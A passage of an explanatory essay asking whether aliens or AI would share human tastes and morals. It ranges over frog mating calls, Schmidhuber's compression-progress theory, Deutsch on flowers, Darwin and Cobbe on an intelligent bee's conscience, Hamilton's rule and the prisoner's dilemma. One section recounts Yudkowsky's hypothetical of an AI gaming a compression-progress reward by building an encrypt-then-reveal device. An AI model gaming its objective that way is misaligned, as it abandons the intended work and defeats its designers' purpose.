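In *Variation in sexual signals and defensive strategies elicits receiver-dependent shifts in attractiveness* (2025), Leavell, Aparicio and colleagues tested 32 female frogs and five bats under more realistic conditions, adding the ripples that a male makes in the water when he calls and when he swats at midges. To the researchers' surprise, the number of chucks alone did not affect the choices of either species. Both still preferred faster callers. A rise of one standard deviation in call rate multiplied a male's odds of attracting females by 2.6 and bats by 1.4. Females also tended to avoid males that swatted a lot, but bats ignored the swatting. So the frogs and bats still shared a preference, but not the one for chucks that made the species famous.

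The female wants a mate, while the bat and the midge want a meal, so it would be odd to say that all three find the call beautiful. Chucks also help a bat locate its prey in cluttered surroundings. Midges came in great numbers even when Bernal played túngara calls in a part of Costa Rica where the species doesn't live. Still, their tastes seem to follow the local food supply. In *Host Call Frequency Drives Attractiveness to an Eavesdropping Micropredator*, Cutajar, Poore and Rowley (2026) put traps with loudspeakers beside streams in Australia. Traps playing a pure 800-hertz tone caught an average of 74 midges in two hours, compared with 0.36 for silent traps. The lowest pitch that attracted midges closely matched the call of the deepest-voiced local frog, and this minimum was higher than in regions with deeper-voiced frogs.

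### Shared ancestors or shared problems

Ryan, one of James's co-authors, attributes the overlap with human tastes to common descent. He says in the University of Texas at Austin's *Which Mating Call to Choose?* that many basic features of nervous and hearing systems have survived from distant ancestors, and that "a neuron is a neuron, whichever animal you find it in." This explanation is plausible for general tendencies of the brain, such as responding more to a changing sound than to a constant one. It is less plausible for ears, since insects evolved theirs separately from vertebrates.

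James and colleagues found no significant difference in how well people's preferences matched those of birds, mammals, frogs and insects, and the monkey was a worse match than the cricket. Common descent alone might predict that people agree most with their closest relatives, but the study included only two mammals and could easily have missed a real difference. Common descent would also predict equal agreement if the inheritance is as old as the neuron, because all 16 species would then share it.

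Convergent evolution could also produce shared tastes. Large bodies generally make deeper sounds than small ones across lineages, so animals that benefit from finding a large mate or avoiding a large rival have reason to attend to pitch. Animals also have to pick out voices in a noisy forest, and a click or trill may make this easier. Some psychologists add that minds like what they can process easily, which might apply to any brain with limited capacity. The present data aren't enough to determine how much each route contributes.

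As with the friendships of chimpanzees, whatever humans and frogs share by inheritance tells us little about an alien. An alien is more likely to share preferences that come from the physics of sound, provided that it can hear and has had something to gain by listening. Even then, it might attend to the same sounds without enjoying them. An alien that hunted by ear, for example, might be drawn to a chorus of túngara frogs for the same reason the bat is, to find prey.

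A machine shares no ancestor with the frog, and any hearing it has comes from microphones, so its closest counterpart among these animals is probably the trained chicken. If engineers reward an artificial network for telling women's faces from men's, it too may respond most strongly to an exaggerated face that it never saw in training, even though nobody intended this. Any match with human taste would depend on people having chosen the faces and the distinction. A network trained to sort the same photographs by age would probably respond most strongly to very old or very young faces instead.

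## Is there a beauty that any intelligent mind would recognise?

An alien would share no ancestor with humans or frogs, so a beauty that every intelligent mind recognised would have to come from something else that all such minds have in common. Candidates include limited memory, which every mind has, and the physics that every mind that does science has to make sense of.

### Saving bits

In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber starts from limited memory. He pictures an observer that stores everything it has seen and keeps looking for shorter ways to describe it. Among comparable things, the most beautiful to that observer is the one it can describe most briefly. A thing is interesting, however, only while the observer is still learning to describe it more briefly. Interest is therefore the rate at which beauty grows:

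I(D, O(t)) ∼ ∂B(D, O(t)) / ∂t

Here D is the thing observed, O(t) is the observer at time t, B is beauty and I is interest. In practice it is easier to count the bits (binary digits) that the observer saves. Let C(p, h) be the number of bits that a method of description p needs to record the observer's whole history h. When the observer improves its method from p_old to p_new, its reward is:

r = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

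Suppose a learner sees two strings of 1,000 bits, one that alternates 010101 and so on, and one produced by tossing a coin. At first it stores both in full. Then it notices the alternation and replaces the first string with the instruction "write 01 five hundred times", which takes perhaps 40 bits and saves about 960. Looking at that string again saves nothing more, because the learner already has the short description. It never finds a shorter description of the coin tosses, however long it looks.

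| String of 1,000 bits | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Reward | Reward for looking again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating 0s and 1s | 1,000 | 40 | 960 | 0 |
| Coin tosses | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Digits of π, to a learner who doesn't recognise them | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Digits of π, to a learner who works out what they are | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 0 |

The numbers 40 and 200 are invented, but a short program can produce the digits of π, which otherwise look random. A dark room and a screen full of white noise are both boring for the reasons in the table, since the room is already as simple as it can get and the noise will never get simpler. Schmidhuber thinks people choose songs in the same way, avoiding both songs they have just heard ten times and songs whose rhythm and tonality are completely strange to them. He also recalls learning to juggle as an adult and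 seeing an "idiotic grin" on his face in the mirror whenever he improved.

Some of this would hold for any mind. There are far fewer short descriptions than long strings, so whatever language a mind uses, it can shorten fewer than one in a thousand of all 1,000-bit strings by 11 bits or more. Almost any record of coin tosses would therefore bore an alien as much as it bores us. Different minds would also agree to some extent about what is simple. If K_A(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces x in a general-purpose programming language A, and K_B(x) is the same for a language B, then:

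|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

The constant c is the same for every x, because a program in one language can always begin with a translator for the other. It hardly matters for an enormous body of data, but for a face or a tune it could be greater than the length of the whole description, so an alien might reasonably disagree with us about which of two tunes is simpler. Real minds also have no general way of finding the shortest program, so they use whatever descriptions they find.

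Schmidhuber says that observers with different senses and different ways of learning will have different tastes. He suggests, for example, that people remember a face by storing how it differs from a prototype built from the faces they have seen. On this theory, a face close to the prototype looks beautiful because it takes few bits to store. An alien's prototype would be an alien face, and a human face would differ from it in almost every respect. By the same reasoning, Voltaire's toad would find his wife beautiful even without sexual attraction.

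*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) revises the theory by defining interest as the compression progress a learner can expect to make, because a learner has to decide what to study before it knows what it will learn. In the paper's mathematical model, the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one, and experiments on three simple kinds of computer showed the same trend. Herrmann and Schmidhuber allow that general intelligences may "perhaps" arrive at a shared idea of what is interesting. But they add that an AI may learn nothing from something that teaches a human, because the two start with different knowledge and learn differently.

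### A better source of bits than art

At a conference in 2009, Schmidhuber proposed compression progress as the goal for an AI, expecting it to lead the AI to do science and make art. Yudkowsky recounts in *Unforeseen maximum* that he objected from the audience that the AI could make much more compression progress by building a device that encrypts long, dull streams of 0s or 1s with a secret key and then reveals the key.

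Suppose the device encrypts a million 0s with a random 128-bit key. The result looks like noise, so the AI needs a million bits to store it. When the device reveals the key, the AI can replace those bits with "a million 0s, encrypted with this key", which takes a few hundred bits and saves nearly a million. The device can then pick a new key and start again. This works only on observers with limited computing power, but those are the observers Schmidhuber's theory is about, and the only kind that could exist. An observer with unlimited computing power would gain nothing from the key, because it would already have found the short description by trying every possible key.

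This is a strong objection to building an AI with that goal. It is a much weaker objection to compression progress as an explanation of human taste, since people want many other things and cannot easily build such a device. They even enjoy mild versions of it, such as crosswords, in which the setter disguises ordinary words so that other people can have the pleasure of recovering them. The objection does show that a mind could share the drive that may lie behind our art and still have no use for art.

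### Liking what is easy

A related theory from psychology has more experiments behind it. In *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure*, Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004) propose that people like a thing more when they can process it more easily. They use this to explain why people tend to like symmetry, strong contrast between a figure and its background, typical examples of a category, and things they have seen before.

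Liking often rises with a pattern's complexity and then falls. According to WordDisk's *Processing fluency theory of aesthetic pleasure*, viewers can tell why a very simple pattern, such as a blank square, is easy to process, so they don't credit the ease to its beauty. They give more credit to a pattern that is easier to process than it looks. They like very complex patterns less because those are hard to process.

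Symmetry should be useful to any mind with limited capacity, because seeing half of a symmetrical figure is enough to work out the rest. But other parts of the theory make a universal standard of beauty less likely. People like the same picture more if they have just seen something related to it. Reber and colleagues conclude that beauty depends on the perceiver's experience of processing, and only partly on the object. Perceivers with different senses would find different things easy to process. For example, an alien that navigated by echolocation might find a rough wall much clearer than a polished one, which can bounce sound away from the listener.

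Perceiving something easily does not have to be pleasant, either. A phone stores a photograph of a clear sky in a smaller file than a photograph of a crowd, but we have no reason to think it prefers the sky. Ease may feel good to humans because our ancestors were usually safe around things they recognised quickly. This is a guess, but if it is right, a species whose predators disguised themselves as familiar objects might find that ease unsettling.

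### Why people like flowers

The physicist Deutsch (2007) makes a bolder argument in *Why Are Flowers Beautiful?*, which he later expanded into a book chapter. Flowers evolved to attract insects and other pollinators, yet humans like them too, even though we do nothing for most of them. According to OnFiction's *David Deutsch on Objective Beauty* (2012), he thinks neither knowledge shared with insects nor an inborn human liking for certain colours and shapes can explain this.

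Deutsch's explanation depends on the distance between sender and receiver. Two toads belong to the same species, so a signal and the taste for it can evolve together, and almost any signal will do. Deutsch calls the result parochial beauty. A flower and a bee have no shared code, so the flower needs a signal that the bee can recognise and that other plants cannot easily fake. Otherwise, those plants would get pollinated without supplying nectar. According to *Is beauty a criterion of truth?* (Pérez, 2023), Deutsch believes that meeting objective standards of beauty is the best way to make a signal hard to forge. He extends the argument to humans because each person's mind holds so much that nobody else knows. An artist therefore has to communicate across a gap as wide as the one between species, and ends up using the same standards as the flower. Deutsch considers this kind of beauty "universal,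 and as objective as the laws of physics."

If he is right, aliens should like flowers, or at least be able to learn to. He accepts that aliens who sensed radio waves instead of light would make art that we couldn't perceive. But humans have built radio telescopes to study quasars, and he sees no reason in principle why we couldn't also give ourselves new senses to appreciate alien art.

Darwin had a simpler explanation for flowers. In the *Origin*, he wrote that they became conspicuous against green leaves so that insects would notice them, and that wind-pollinated flowers are never brightly coloured. People also notice bright things against a green background. If people like what they can pick out easily, they could enjoy flowers even if there were no objective standard of beauty.

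Some signals between species also fail to please us. *Rafflesia* flowers attract flies by smelling of rotting meat, which humans find revolting. Flowers are not especially hard to forge, either. Many orchids offer no nectar and attract insects by resembling flowers that do. The peacock's tail raises the opposite problem. It evolved as a signal within one species, so its beauty should be limited to that species, yet people of many cultures admire it.

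Deutsch's account could be tested by adapting the online game in which James and colleagues asked people to choose between mating calls. Players would instead choose between two flowers, one of which bees are known to prefer. If signals between species meet a higher standard than signals within a species, people should agree with bees about flowers much more often than they agreed with animals about calls. A similar rate of agreement would leave little reason to prefer Deutsch's explanation to Darwin's, though it would not refute Deutsch, since bees may also choose flowers by scent or by ultraviolet markings that humans can't see.

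### Elegance in mathematics and physics

Many mathematicians and physicists rely in their work on a sense of beauty, which they usually call elegance. Deutsch thinks deep truths are often beautiful, and that good theories resemble good art because both are hard to alter without making them worse. The philosopher Strevens, in *The War Against Beauty*, agrees that elegance is often a sign of truth, even though scientists keep it out of their public arguments. Aliens who did physics would be studying the same universe, so they might admire the same equations.

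Any scientist has a good reason to favour simple theories. Suppose ten measurements lie close to a straight line, with small errors. A straight line has two adjustable numbers and will miss most of the points slightly. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through every point exactly, but only by bending to fit the errors, so its prediction for an eleventh measurement will often be wildly wrong. An alien who wanted to predict that measurement would also need some way of preferring the line.

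Elegance can mislead, though. In 1596 Johannes Kepler explained the spacing of the six known planets by nesting the five regular solids between their orbits, a beautiful but wrong idea. In the 1950s many physicists expected the laws of nature to treat left and right alike, until experiments showed that the weak nuclear force does not. In *Different beauties*, from Why Are We Here?, the physicist Marcelo Gleiser says that people who see symmetry as nature's hidden code are "missing half of the story."

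A mind could also favour simple theories without finding them beautiful. *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, from If Anyone Builds It, considers the argument that an AI would need a sense of beauty because mathematicians use theirs to make discoveries. It replies that an AI would need to do the same work but could do it another way. The chess program Stockfish beats the best human players without enjoying its wins. Similarly, an AI could score each theory by adding the bits needed to state it to the bits needed to correct its errors, then pick the theory with the lowest total. If Anyone Builds It also describes a possible AI that cares about symmetry, though not a very human kind, and that likes its code to use memory elegantly because this was once useful in training.

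A mind like the one that adds up bits would value elegance only for its usefulness. Many mathematicians seem to value it for its own sake as well. They look for prettier proofs of theorems already proved, and are delighted to find them. A mind that cared only about true theorems would have less reason to do this, though it might still look if shorter proofs tended to suggest new results. So if aliens sent us an elegant proof, we couldn't be sure that they had enjoyed it.

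### Showing off to aliens

The anthropologist Barkow (2014), in *Extraterrestrial Evolutionary Psychology*, draws on sexual selection to suggest that aliens would probably appreciate human art, or at least "recognize our art as art," which would not require them to share our sense of beauty. He uses a theory from the psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2001), who proposes in *Aesthetic fitness* that human art evolved, like the ornaments of other animals, to display good health, brains and genes to possible mates. Barkow reasons that aliens may also have become intelligent partly by choosing clever and skilful mates. They would then have a history of showing off, perhaps by decorating their tools more than was useful. An alien of this kind could see that the carving on a wooden spoon did not make the spoon work better, and guess that someone had carved it to show off their skill.

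This depends on Miller's theory of art, which is disputed. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks art is a by-product of pleasures humans already had and our skill at satisfying them. He called it "cheesecake for the mind", according to an interview published by ProSocial World (2017). Aliens without those pleasures might find little appeal in a painting. Miller's theory also relies on ornaments revealing good genes, an effect that Mead and Arnold think is probably small.

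The economist Robin Hanson raised a different objection in Cato Unbound. Any aliens we meet are likely to be millions of years more advanced than we are, so he expects them to be adapted to their recent surroundings rather than to the ones in which they first evolved. He doubts that they would still reproduce sexually, since engineers almost never design things by mixing random parts of older designs. They might still put on dramatic demonstrations to get others to adopt their designs, but he isn't sure these would count as art.

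In Cato Unbound's *Evolution Won't Go Away* (2014), Barkow agrees that advanced aliens would edit their genes, but asks why they would choose to change their core psychology. Their psychology could change without anyone choosing it if, as Hanson originally argued, competition would keep shaping what aliens want as well as how they get it. Both views are speculative because we have no aliens to study.

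Even if Barkow is right, recognising art is very different from liking it. A biologist who finds a bowerbird's bower can recognise it as a courtship display without feeling its appeal. Barkow himself doesn't count on art to win goodwill. He warns that some aliens might be hostile to every other intelligent species, and suggests that abstract art would probably be the safest thing to send.

### What an alien might hear in a fugue

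The two Voyager spacecraft, launched in 1977, carry a recording of Glenn Gould playing a prelude and fugue by Bach. In a fugue, one voice introduces a theme and the others take it up in turn, often at a different pitch. A listener who notices this can store the theme once, with a list of when it returns. Aliens who measured the record's groove without ever hearing the music might still find this pattern and use it to store the recording in fewer bits.

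Order that takes some effort to find is the feature of beauty that other minds have the strongest general reason to value, because it helps any mind that has limited memory or has to predict what comes next. Contrast with the background also has a general rationale, since no mind can respond to a signal it hasn't noticed. The case for skill is narrower. A difficult performance would impress creatures that judge one another by such displays, but others might see no point in it.

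Most of what people love about the piece has no such rationale. The notes fall within the range of human hearing and pass at a speed that suits human attention. Their consonance has a basis in physics, but budgerigars have shown no preference for it. The mood depends on listeners' human bodies and the musical traditions they have learned. The same is true of much visual art, which is full of human faces and colours chosen for human eyes.

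These arguments also don't show that an alien would have to enjoy the order it found. Humans may take pleasure in patterns because that pleasure led our ancestors to look for them. Aliens whose ancestors needed the same encouragement might feel something similar, but aliens who looked for patterns only when they had a use for them could follow every entry of a fugue without feeling any pleasure.

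## Would an intelligent bee or termite have human morals?

Darwin thought morals could differ between species as much as tastes do. In *The Descent of Man* he imagined people living under the same conditions as hive-bees. Unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. He still expected these people to have a conscience.

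Real bees do something close to this. In autumn, honeybee workers, which are all female, drive the male drones out of the hive to starve. Queens kill rival queens, though usually their sisters rather than their daughters. Darwin presumably meant "conditions" to include a bee's evolutionary history as well as life in a hive, since a child who grew up among bees would still have human instincts. Lillehammer points out in *Methods of Ethics and the Descent of Man* that the passage leaves this unclear.

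### How a bee could feel guilty

Darwin thought that any animal with strong social instincts would "inevitably" acquire a moral sense once it became about as intelligent as a human, but he did not expect all such animals to approve of the same things.

His argument begins with an animal that enjoys company, feels some sympathy for its companions and helps them, and then becomes intelligent enough to remember what it did and why. Its attachment to its companions is always there, but hunger disappears after a meal and is hard to recall vividly. If the animal once deserted its companions to eat, it will feel bad when it remembers this later, because it is no longer hungry but is still attached to them. Once it can speak, the others can tell it how they expect it to behave, and behaving that way becomes a habit. In an 1871 letter quoted by the Darwin Correspondence Project, Darwin gave the example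 of a pointer, a dog trained to stand still when it finds game. If the sight of a hare tempts it to rush in, it will afterwards be dissatisfied with itself.

The argument works for any lasting instinct. A bee with a permanent urge to rid the hive of drones might spare one out of a passing fondness, then feel guilty long afterwards. But this guilt requires conflicting desires, so an animal that only ever wanted the good of its hive would have nothing to regret, however clever it became.

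The Irish philosopher Frances Power Cobbe doubted that this process would produce a conscience at all. In her essay "Darwinism in Morals" (1871), reprinted in Stone's *Frances Power Cobbe*, she imagines two cases at sea. In one, a man accidentally causes his friend's death while trying to save him. In the other, a man deliberately withholds the means of rescue out of jealousy or anger. The first man will feel regret, but the second will feel remorse for the rest of his life, even if he knows nobody will ever find out. Cobbe thought Darwin had explained only the regret.

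Darwin's theory can distinguish the two men, because only the jealous one acted on a passing impulse against a lasting attachment. It is less able to explain why he feels guilt in particular. Someone who skips a party out of laziness may also wish the next morning that they had gone, but nobody would call that remorse. Public opinion might explain the guilt, since the jealous man knows his neighbours would disapprove. An intelligent bee would probably also live among others who judged its conduct, so the same explanation might apply to it.

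### Cobbe's compass and Sidgwick's superior bee

Cobbe objected even more to the idea that a conscience could approve of killing one's brothers, though she accepted that duties depend on circumstances. She compared morality to geometry, in which we can prove that a triangle has half the area of a rectangle with the same base and height, but still have to measure the fields. Likewise, she held that the principle of benevolence is fixed, but we learn from experience who needs what. In a world where nobody needed food, for example, there would be no duty to feed the hungry.

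Cobbe could not see how benevolence could ever include killing drones, as worker bees do. People had believed that conscience, despite its errors, was a rough guide to one true morality. To her, Darwin seemed to be saying that conscience could lead to any morality and be equally trustworthy. In another passage, which Lillehammer quotes, she complains that this would make human morality a "provincial prejudice", at which better-informed people on Mars might smile. Cobbe believed that right and wrong were the same for every intelligent being because they came from God.

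As evidence, she claimed that no society had ever come to regard killing as a duty merely because it was useful. She relied on lurid Victorian reports about Fuegians and the Chinese, which are poor evidence of what those people felt. She also made an exception for acts that people believe God has commanded, so human sacrifice could not count against her claim.

Darwin replied through his wife that even among intelligent hive-bees, the principle of acting for the good of the community would "still hold sovereign sway" (*From Emma Darwin to F. P. Cobbe*, 1871). The philosopher Henry Sidgwick defended Darwin on similar grounds in a June 1872 review of Cobbe's essays. According to Stone, in a shorter book also called *Frances Power Cobbe*, Sidgwick took Darwin to mean only that different circumstances call for different ways of promoting the general happiness.

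Sidgwick was also confident that a "superior bee" would look for "a milder solution" to the population question. (An online transcription of *The Descent of Man* has "popular question", but Lillehammer quotes it as "population", which fits Darwin's answer.) In a footnote to his second edition, Darwin called Sidgwick's discussion able but doubted that the bee's solution would be milder. He wrote that many human societies had dealt with the same problem by killing baby girls. Stone says that Darwin sided with Sidgwick against Cobbe, which is true about the common good but not about whether the bee would be milder.

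The disagreement is about what reflection does. Cobbe thought a reflective mind works out its duties from principles that every rational being can know. Darwin thought it compares its impulses and sides with the more lasting one, so a bee that thought harder might only become more committed to killing drones. Sidgwick, a utilitarian, seems to assume that the bee would come to see a drone's suffering as bad in itself. A bee that cared only about the hive would look for a more efficient solution rather than a kinder one. Raising fewer drones might be both, but a more efficient solution wouldn't always be kinder. There is a much larger dispute about whether intelligence makes minds more likely to care about everyone's happiness.

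A shared concern for "the good of the community" would also amount to little moral agreement. Lillehammer notes that it would commit Darwin to approving of infanticide wherever the practice helped a community. The science writer Arabella Buckley wrote in 1881 that ants care for members of their own nest "more as parts of the community than as individuals". Vertebrates, by contrast, begin with a parent's feeling for its own young and extend it to others. Stone takes this as a reply to Cobbe, because human consciences will then resist sacrificing a brother for the good of the whole. Bees, however, would still have the morals Cobbe feared.

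### The ethics of a ten-kilogram termite

A century later, the entomologist E. O. Wilson opened *Comparative Social Theory* (Wilson, 1979), a lecture at the University of Michigan, by speaking as a scholar from an invented termite civilisation. His termites weigh ten kilograms, write in scents, and have universities that teach the natural sciences, the social sciences and the "termitities". They regard their moral rules as mostly self-evident and universal.

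Under these rules, the caste system is sacred, personal rights are evil, and it is wicked for a worker to reproduce. Termites deeply love their fertile siblings but hate them from the moment they mate. A sick or injured termite gladly offers itself as food, since "it is more blessed to be eaten than to eat". Termites also find it beautiful to eat from a nestmate's anus after shedding their skin. Many termites lose the gut microbes they need to digest wood when they moult, and have to get them back from their nestmates this way.

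A few termite biologists suggest that all this merely reflects the peculiar history of termites, and the other scholars are furious.

Wilson concluded that human nature and morality occupy "only a tiny section" of the possibilities. He said zoologists can see this because they compare tens of thousands of social species, from colonial invertebrates to mammals, while sociologists study one in detail. But as far as anyone knows, the other species don't have moral codes, so comparing their behaviour shows only that there are many ways to live together. To conclude that many moralities are possible, Wilson had to put termites' current behaviour into words and assume that becoming intelligent would not change it. He did not try to measure the range of possibilities, so "tiny" is an impression.

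He also considered whether civilisation can evolve by only one route. That route might require communication mainly by sight and sound, a brain of at least ten billion neurons, and a social life more like a mammal's than an insect's. All civilisations would then be at least roughly like ours, and one might even derive a universal ethics by studying how they evolve. Wilson very much doubted this, though he gave little argument against it. The idea has some merit. A worker that does a few simple tasks all its life may gain little from a large brain that uses a lot of energy, and no insect with castes has come anywhere near human intelligence. But insects may have small brains mostly because of how they breathe and support their bodies, and a social species with a different body plan would not have those limits.

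### Why workers evict their brothers

Darwin explained the killings by saying that they helped the community. Hale (2021), in *Charles Darwin, sexual selection and the evolution of other-regarding ethics*, recounts a long dispute among historians about what he meant. Some think he had competition between whole groups in mind, while others emphasise that his groups consisted largely of relatives. Since 1964 biologists have had a precise way to think about relatives, which they call Hamilton's rule after W. D. Hamilton. A gene that makes an animal help a relative tends to spread when:

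rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number the relative gains, and r is their relatedness, the share of the helper's genes that the relative is expected to carry through recent common ancestry. For human brothers and sisters, r is 1/2. If a woman has one fewer child because she helped her sister, and her sister has three more as a result, rb is 1.5 and c is 1, so the tendency to help spreads. If the sister has only one more, rb is 0.5 and the tendency doesn't spread.

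Bees have unusual genetics. A drone hatches from an unfertilised egg, so he has one set of genes, all from his mother, and no father. A worker has two sets, one from each parent. Because a drone has only one set to pass on, all his daughters receive exactly the same genes from him. Two workers with the same father therefore share the whole paternal half of their genes, and on average half of the maternal half:

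r = (1/2 × 1) + (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4

A worker and her brother share nothing on the father's side:

r = (1/2 × 0) + (1/2 × 1/2) = 1/4

A honeybee worker is three times as closely related to a full sister as to a brother, but the queen mates with many males, so most of a worker's sisters are half-sisters. If ten drones father equal numbers of workers, two workers have the same father only a tenth of the time, and their average relatedness is (1/2 × 1/10) + 1/4 = 0.30, compared with 0.25 between a worker and her brother. A threefold difference in relatedness therefore doesn't explain why workers kill drones.

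| A worker's relatedness to | One father in the hive | Ten fathers in the hive |
|---|---|---|
| Her sister | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Her brother | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Her own son | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Her sister's son | 0.375 | 0.15 |

If a colony has ten fathers, a worker's average relatedness to her sisters (0.30) is only slightly higher than to her brothers (0.25), so selection favours evicting drones mainly because of the season. Suppose that evicting a drone in autumn lowers his chance of breeding by only 0.01, because he is unlikely to find a queen before he dies, and that the honey he would have eaten raises the expected number of sister queens that breed by 0.02. (These numbers are invented, and they treat a breeding male and a breeding female as equally valuable.) The loss is 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025 and the gain is 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.006, so selection favours eviction. If the same drone had a 0.1 chance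 of breeding in May, the loss from evicting him would be 0.025, which is more than the gain, and selection would favour feeding him.

The last two rows of the table show a source of conflict within the hive. Workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which become sons. When a hive's workers have ten fathers between them, a worker's genes do best if she has sons and the other workers don't, because she is less closely related to her sisters' sons than to the queen's. Honeybee workers eat most of the eggs that other workers lay. Darwin's theory of conscience requires a private temptation and many neighbours who disapprove of it. An intelligent bee with this history would have both, and she might well consider it a crime for a worker to have a son.

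We can't infer from any of this what the bee would feel. Hamilton's rule predicts which behaviour spreads, but workers could evict drones out of duty, disgust or no particular feeling.

Termites show that relatedness is only part of the explanation. Both sexes have two sets of genes, as in humans. If a king and queen who are unrelated to each other found a colony, their workers are full siblings with a relatedness of 1/2, the same as in a human family. Yet human brothers and sisters don't divide into breeders and sterile workers. The difference must come from how much helping benefits relatives and how much the helper gives up. A young termite in a log has food all around it and walls that are easy to defend. If it leaves to start its own colony, it will probably die, so it gives up very little by staying to help.

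If Anyone Builds It suggests that aliens with family structures like those of ants would not need the general sense of alliance and fair exchange that was useful to our ancestors. This is plausible if we compare groups of the same size. In a town of 50,000 people, the average relatedness between two residents is close to zero. In a termite colony of 50,000 it could be 1/2, so family feeling might be enough to keep the whole colony cooperating. But honeybee workers eat eggs laid by other workers, which shows that even a colony of relatives can need rules and enforcement.

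### Why people wince

Humans extend some sympathy to people outside their families, and often to other species. Yudkowsky and Soares, writing on If Anyone Builds It, explain part of this as a side effect of our ancestors predicting one another by imagining themselves in the other's place. The brain has a special mode for doing this, but the mode isn't fully separated from the person's own feelings, so people feel some of the pain they imagine. If the separation had been better, our ancestors might have predicted one another just as well without feeling that pain.

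Darwin had already considered a similar, older theory from Adam Smith and Alexander Bain. They argued that seeing someone else hungry or cold revives memories of our own hunger or cold, and that we help in order to relieve ourselves. Darwin objected that we feel far more sympathy for someone we love than for someone we are indifferent to. If sympathy came only from imagining pain, a stranger's injury should distress us as much as a friend's. He concluded that selection had strengthened sympathy because communities with the most sympathetic members raised the most young.

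Sympathy could still have begun with the leak, and Yudkowsky and Soares allow that people sometimes switch the feeling off. But if selection then strengthened sympathy towards friends and weakened it towards enemies, sympathy is less of an accident than they suggest, and other social species are more likely to evolve it.

An intelligent bee might readily wince at a nestmate's pain, because their brains are very similar and she could use her own as a model of her nestmate's. She might have little use for this shortcut, though, if she rarely had to guess which of her sisters was about to betray her. It would also work less well on drones, whose senses and way of life differ from a worker's. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI can't use the shortcut at all, because training doesn't start from a human-like brain that could serve as a model of people.

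Selection for sympathy within a group doesn't explain kindness to everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares think that this also depended on a cultural accident. They credit Christianity with an important role in ending slavery, because it taught that God had made all human beings and that they were equal in the eyes of Heaven. That belief also helped the religion spread by giving Christians a reason to send missionaries to distant peoples. A species with different brains would have responded differently at each step, and its history would have drifted further and further from ours.

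This is close to a history that Cobbe herself proposed in 1874. According to Stone, Cobbe had come to believe that people originally took pleasure in one another's pain, and that religions taught them sympathy, first for their own group and eventually, through Christianity, for every creature that can feel. Cobbe saw this as steady progress towards a fixed moral law, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares see a lucky course of events that could easily have gone differently.

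A single history can't settle which of them is right. Christians also owned slaves and quoted the Bible to defend slavery, so the doctrine was clearly not enough by itself. Buddhists were teaching compassion for all sentient beings centuries before Christianity existed, which suggests that humans can arrive at the idea in more than one way. But Buddhists and Christians have the same kind of brain. If that brain makes universal kindness easy to learn, humans could keep rediscovering an idea that never occurs to termites.

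### Sex, status and aliens

Barkow, the anthropologist who thinks aliens would recognise our art, expects more common ground. In Cato Unbound, he bets that if humans still exist in a million years, their lives "will still revolve around sex and status". He expects the same of aliens because he sees no reason for them or us to edit our basic psychology. Few human parents, he points out, would want children who couldn't defend themselves.

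Barkow's evidence is mostly about how long a psychology can last. Sharks have existed for 450 million years, and he thinks chimpanzees and humans still share the same basic emotions after five to seven million years of separate evolution. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks old species must change. But chimpanzees are our relatives, so the emotions we share with them aren't evidence that aliens would have started with a similar psychology.

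Social insects are an awkward case for him. Most honeybees and termites are workers that never mate, and in Wilson's civilisation it would be morally scandalous for a worker to want a sex life. The case for a shared interest in status is stronger than the case for sex. In many species of paper wasp, the females on a nest fight for rank, and the highest-ranking one lays most of the eggs. Wasps and apes evolved their hierarchies separately, so this is an example of convergence. It suggests that status would matter to aliens wherever individuals compete with their companions for the chance to breed. It probably wouldn't matter in the same way to a caste that had nothing to compete for.

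Barkow doesn't think shared drives would make aliens friendly. Hanson argues that very old civilisations would be hostile only when it suited their ends, but Barkow replies that "ancient xenophobes may simply have learned to be very efficient at extermination." He also says that an anthropologist can learn another people's language and, within a year or two, recognise familiar themes in their gossip. A human visitor might do the same among aliens who competed for mates and rank, but much of that gossip might be about how to get rid of the visitor.

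## Does living together push any society towards fairness and kindness?

Barkow looked for common ground with aliens in drives such as sex, but most termites never mate. A more general argument starts from a problem that almost every society has. Its members do better by working together than alone, but each of them can often do better still by enjoying the benefits and leaving the work to others. If this problem has only a few good solutions, separate species might converge on the same ones, and some of these might look like fairness, loyalty or forgiveness.

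### One meeting and many

Game theorists represent the problem as the prisoner's dilemma. Imagine two alien traders who swap sealed crates and fly off before opening them. Each can cooperate by sending a full crate or defect by sending an empty one. With commonly used payoffs, a trader gets:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Trader cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Trader defects | 5 | 1 |

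If the traders will never meet again, each does better by defecting. Sending an empty crate earns 5 rather than 3 if the other crate is full, and 1 rather than 0 if it is empty. So both send empty crates and get 1 each, when they could have got 3 each by sending full ones. Being cleverer wouldn't help them as long as each cares only about its own payoff and can't affect what the other sends.

Now suppose that after each swap there is a probability p that they will meet again, and that each trader cooperates until the other cheats and then defects forever. A trader who always cooperates can expect a total of:

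3 + 3p + 3p² + … = 3/(1 − p)

A trader who cheats at the first meeting gets 5 once and 1 at every later meeting:

5 + p + p² + … = 5 + p/(1 − p)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3/(1 − p) ≥ 5 + p/(1 − p). Multiplying both sides by 1 − p gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4p, so p must be at least 1/2.

| Chance of another meeting | Total from cooperating | Total from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 |
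| 0.2 | 3.75 | 5.25 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 |

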